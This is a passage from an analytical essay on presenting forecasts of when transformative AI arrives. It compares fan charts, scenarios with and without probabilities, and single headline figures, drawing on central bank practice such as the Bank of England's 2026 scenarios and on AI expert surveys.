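Most participants were also far too confident. McMahon and colleagues asked for limits that would almost certainly contain the true value, but at every stage, 65% to 75% of participants gave a range narrower than the middle half of past inflation. Fan charts covering 90% of outcomes widened people's ranges a little, while charts covering 70% had no clear effect at first. That favours publishing wide ranges instead of quartiles. For a survey like LEAP, however, analysts would have to get the outer parts of a wide range from fitted curves, because respondents give no estimates beyond the quartiles.

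An earlier laboratory experiment gives some support for reporting a single number. Rholes and Petersen (2020) found that adding a full distribution to a central bank's point forecast made participants' own forecasts less accurate and reduced the bank's credibility. But participants' expectations helped determine inflation in that experiment, so a number everyone accepted could steady the economy. The public's expectations probably have much less influence on when AI arrives.

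McMahon and colleagues showed only forecasts with a single peak and did not test scenarios. Their results support showing uncertainty, but we can't infer from them whether readers would notice a gap in a curve or understand a forecast divided into routes.

### Scenarios with and without probabilities

The Bank for International Settlements found that about 45% of 25 central banks published scenarios in 2025, up from about 25% before the pandemic, while almost three-quarters still published fan charts. In April 2026 the war in Iran made energy prices so uncertain that the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central forecast. Reuters (2026) reported that in the mildest scenario, inflation would peak at a little over 3.5% and then fall back below 2%.

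In *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that published scenarios A, B and C, explained that they increased both the energy shock and its effect on wages and other prices, so readers could not separate the two causes. Showing every combination would have required nine scenarios.

The three scenarios were not equally likely either. A and B were near the middle of the range of possibilities, but C assumed energy prices at about the 95th percentile. Taylor calculated that the Bank's usual central forecast would have fallen between A and B, so anyone who assumed that B, the middle scenario, was the central forecast would have expected too much inflation. Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, has warned that people tend to make this assumption when they see an odd number of scenarios. Taylor suggests publishing probabilities with the scenarios.

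The choice of scenarios can mislead too. Central banks rarely publish more than one or two at a time, which draws attention away from other risks that may be as important. Mild scenarios are more likely, but readers learn little from them and may see the more informative severe ones as too improbable to matter.

LEAP's three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 do come with numbers, although strictly speaking these are forecasts of how the panel will vote. LEAP asks which scenario will match reality most closely, so together the three cover every possible future, even if none happens exactly as written. But they only describe the world in 2030, and after "slow" progress, transformative AI could arrive in 2040, in 2060 or never.

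Scenarios without probabilities are a poor basis for dividing resources. In the earlier effort-splitting example, an organisation should put about 1% of its effort into the fast route if that route has a 10% chance, and about 99% if it has a 90% chance, so it can't choose a split from a report that only describes the fast and slow routes. A reader who treats all scenarios as equally likely will also be influenced by how many there are. If the report splits the slow route into two versions, the probability that reader gives the fast route falls from a half to a third, although nothing about AI has changed.

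Scenarios without probabilities still have a use. Experts who can't agree on the odds can test whether a plan would survive each scenario.

### The case for choosing a headline

Adamczewski believes that survey organisers should publish a single headline result, because one will spread whatever they do. He thinks trying to prevent this by reporting HLMI and FAOL separately is largely futile. Of the seven papers he found that gave either date, six gave only the HLMI date. He is only moderately confident that combining the two questions is an improvement, but very confident that organisers should show the range of responses.

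Taylor similarly warns that if central banks don't give a central view, markets and commentators will supply one. He did this himself in his speech, less than eight weeks after the Bank published its scenarios without a central forecast. He calculated the missing forecast and published it as "Scenario T".

These are good reasons for forecasters to write the headline themselves, but it doesn't have to be a year. The forecaster in the running example could offer "an even chance by 2032, otherwise not before 2055", which is short enough to repeat and shows the gap. If there is room for only one number, the chance of arrival by a stated date is usually better than a mean or median year. A forecast of "50% by 2035" cannot put AI's arrival in an impossible year, still works if AI may never arrive, and changes only slightly when the forecaster's beliefs change slightly.

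A probability for a single date leaves out a lot. A second forecaster, with a bell curve centred on 2035, would give the same figure. The choice of date also affects the impression the figure makes, because the first forecaster could just as truthfully announce "25% by 2030" or "75% by 2060". Survey organisers can reduce the temptation to pick a convenient date by choosing one before they see the answers and using the same date in every round.
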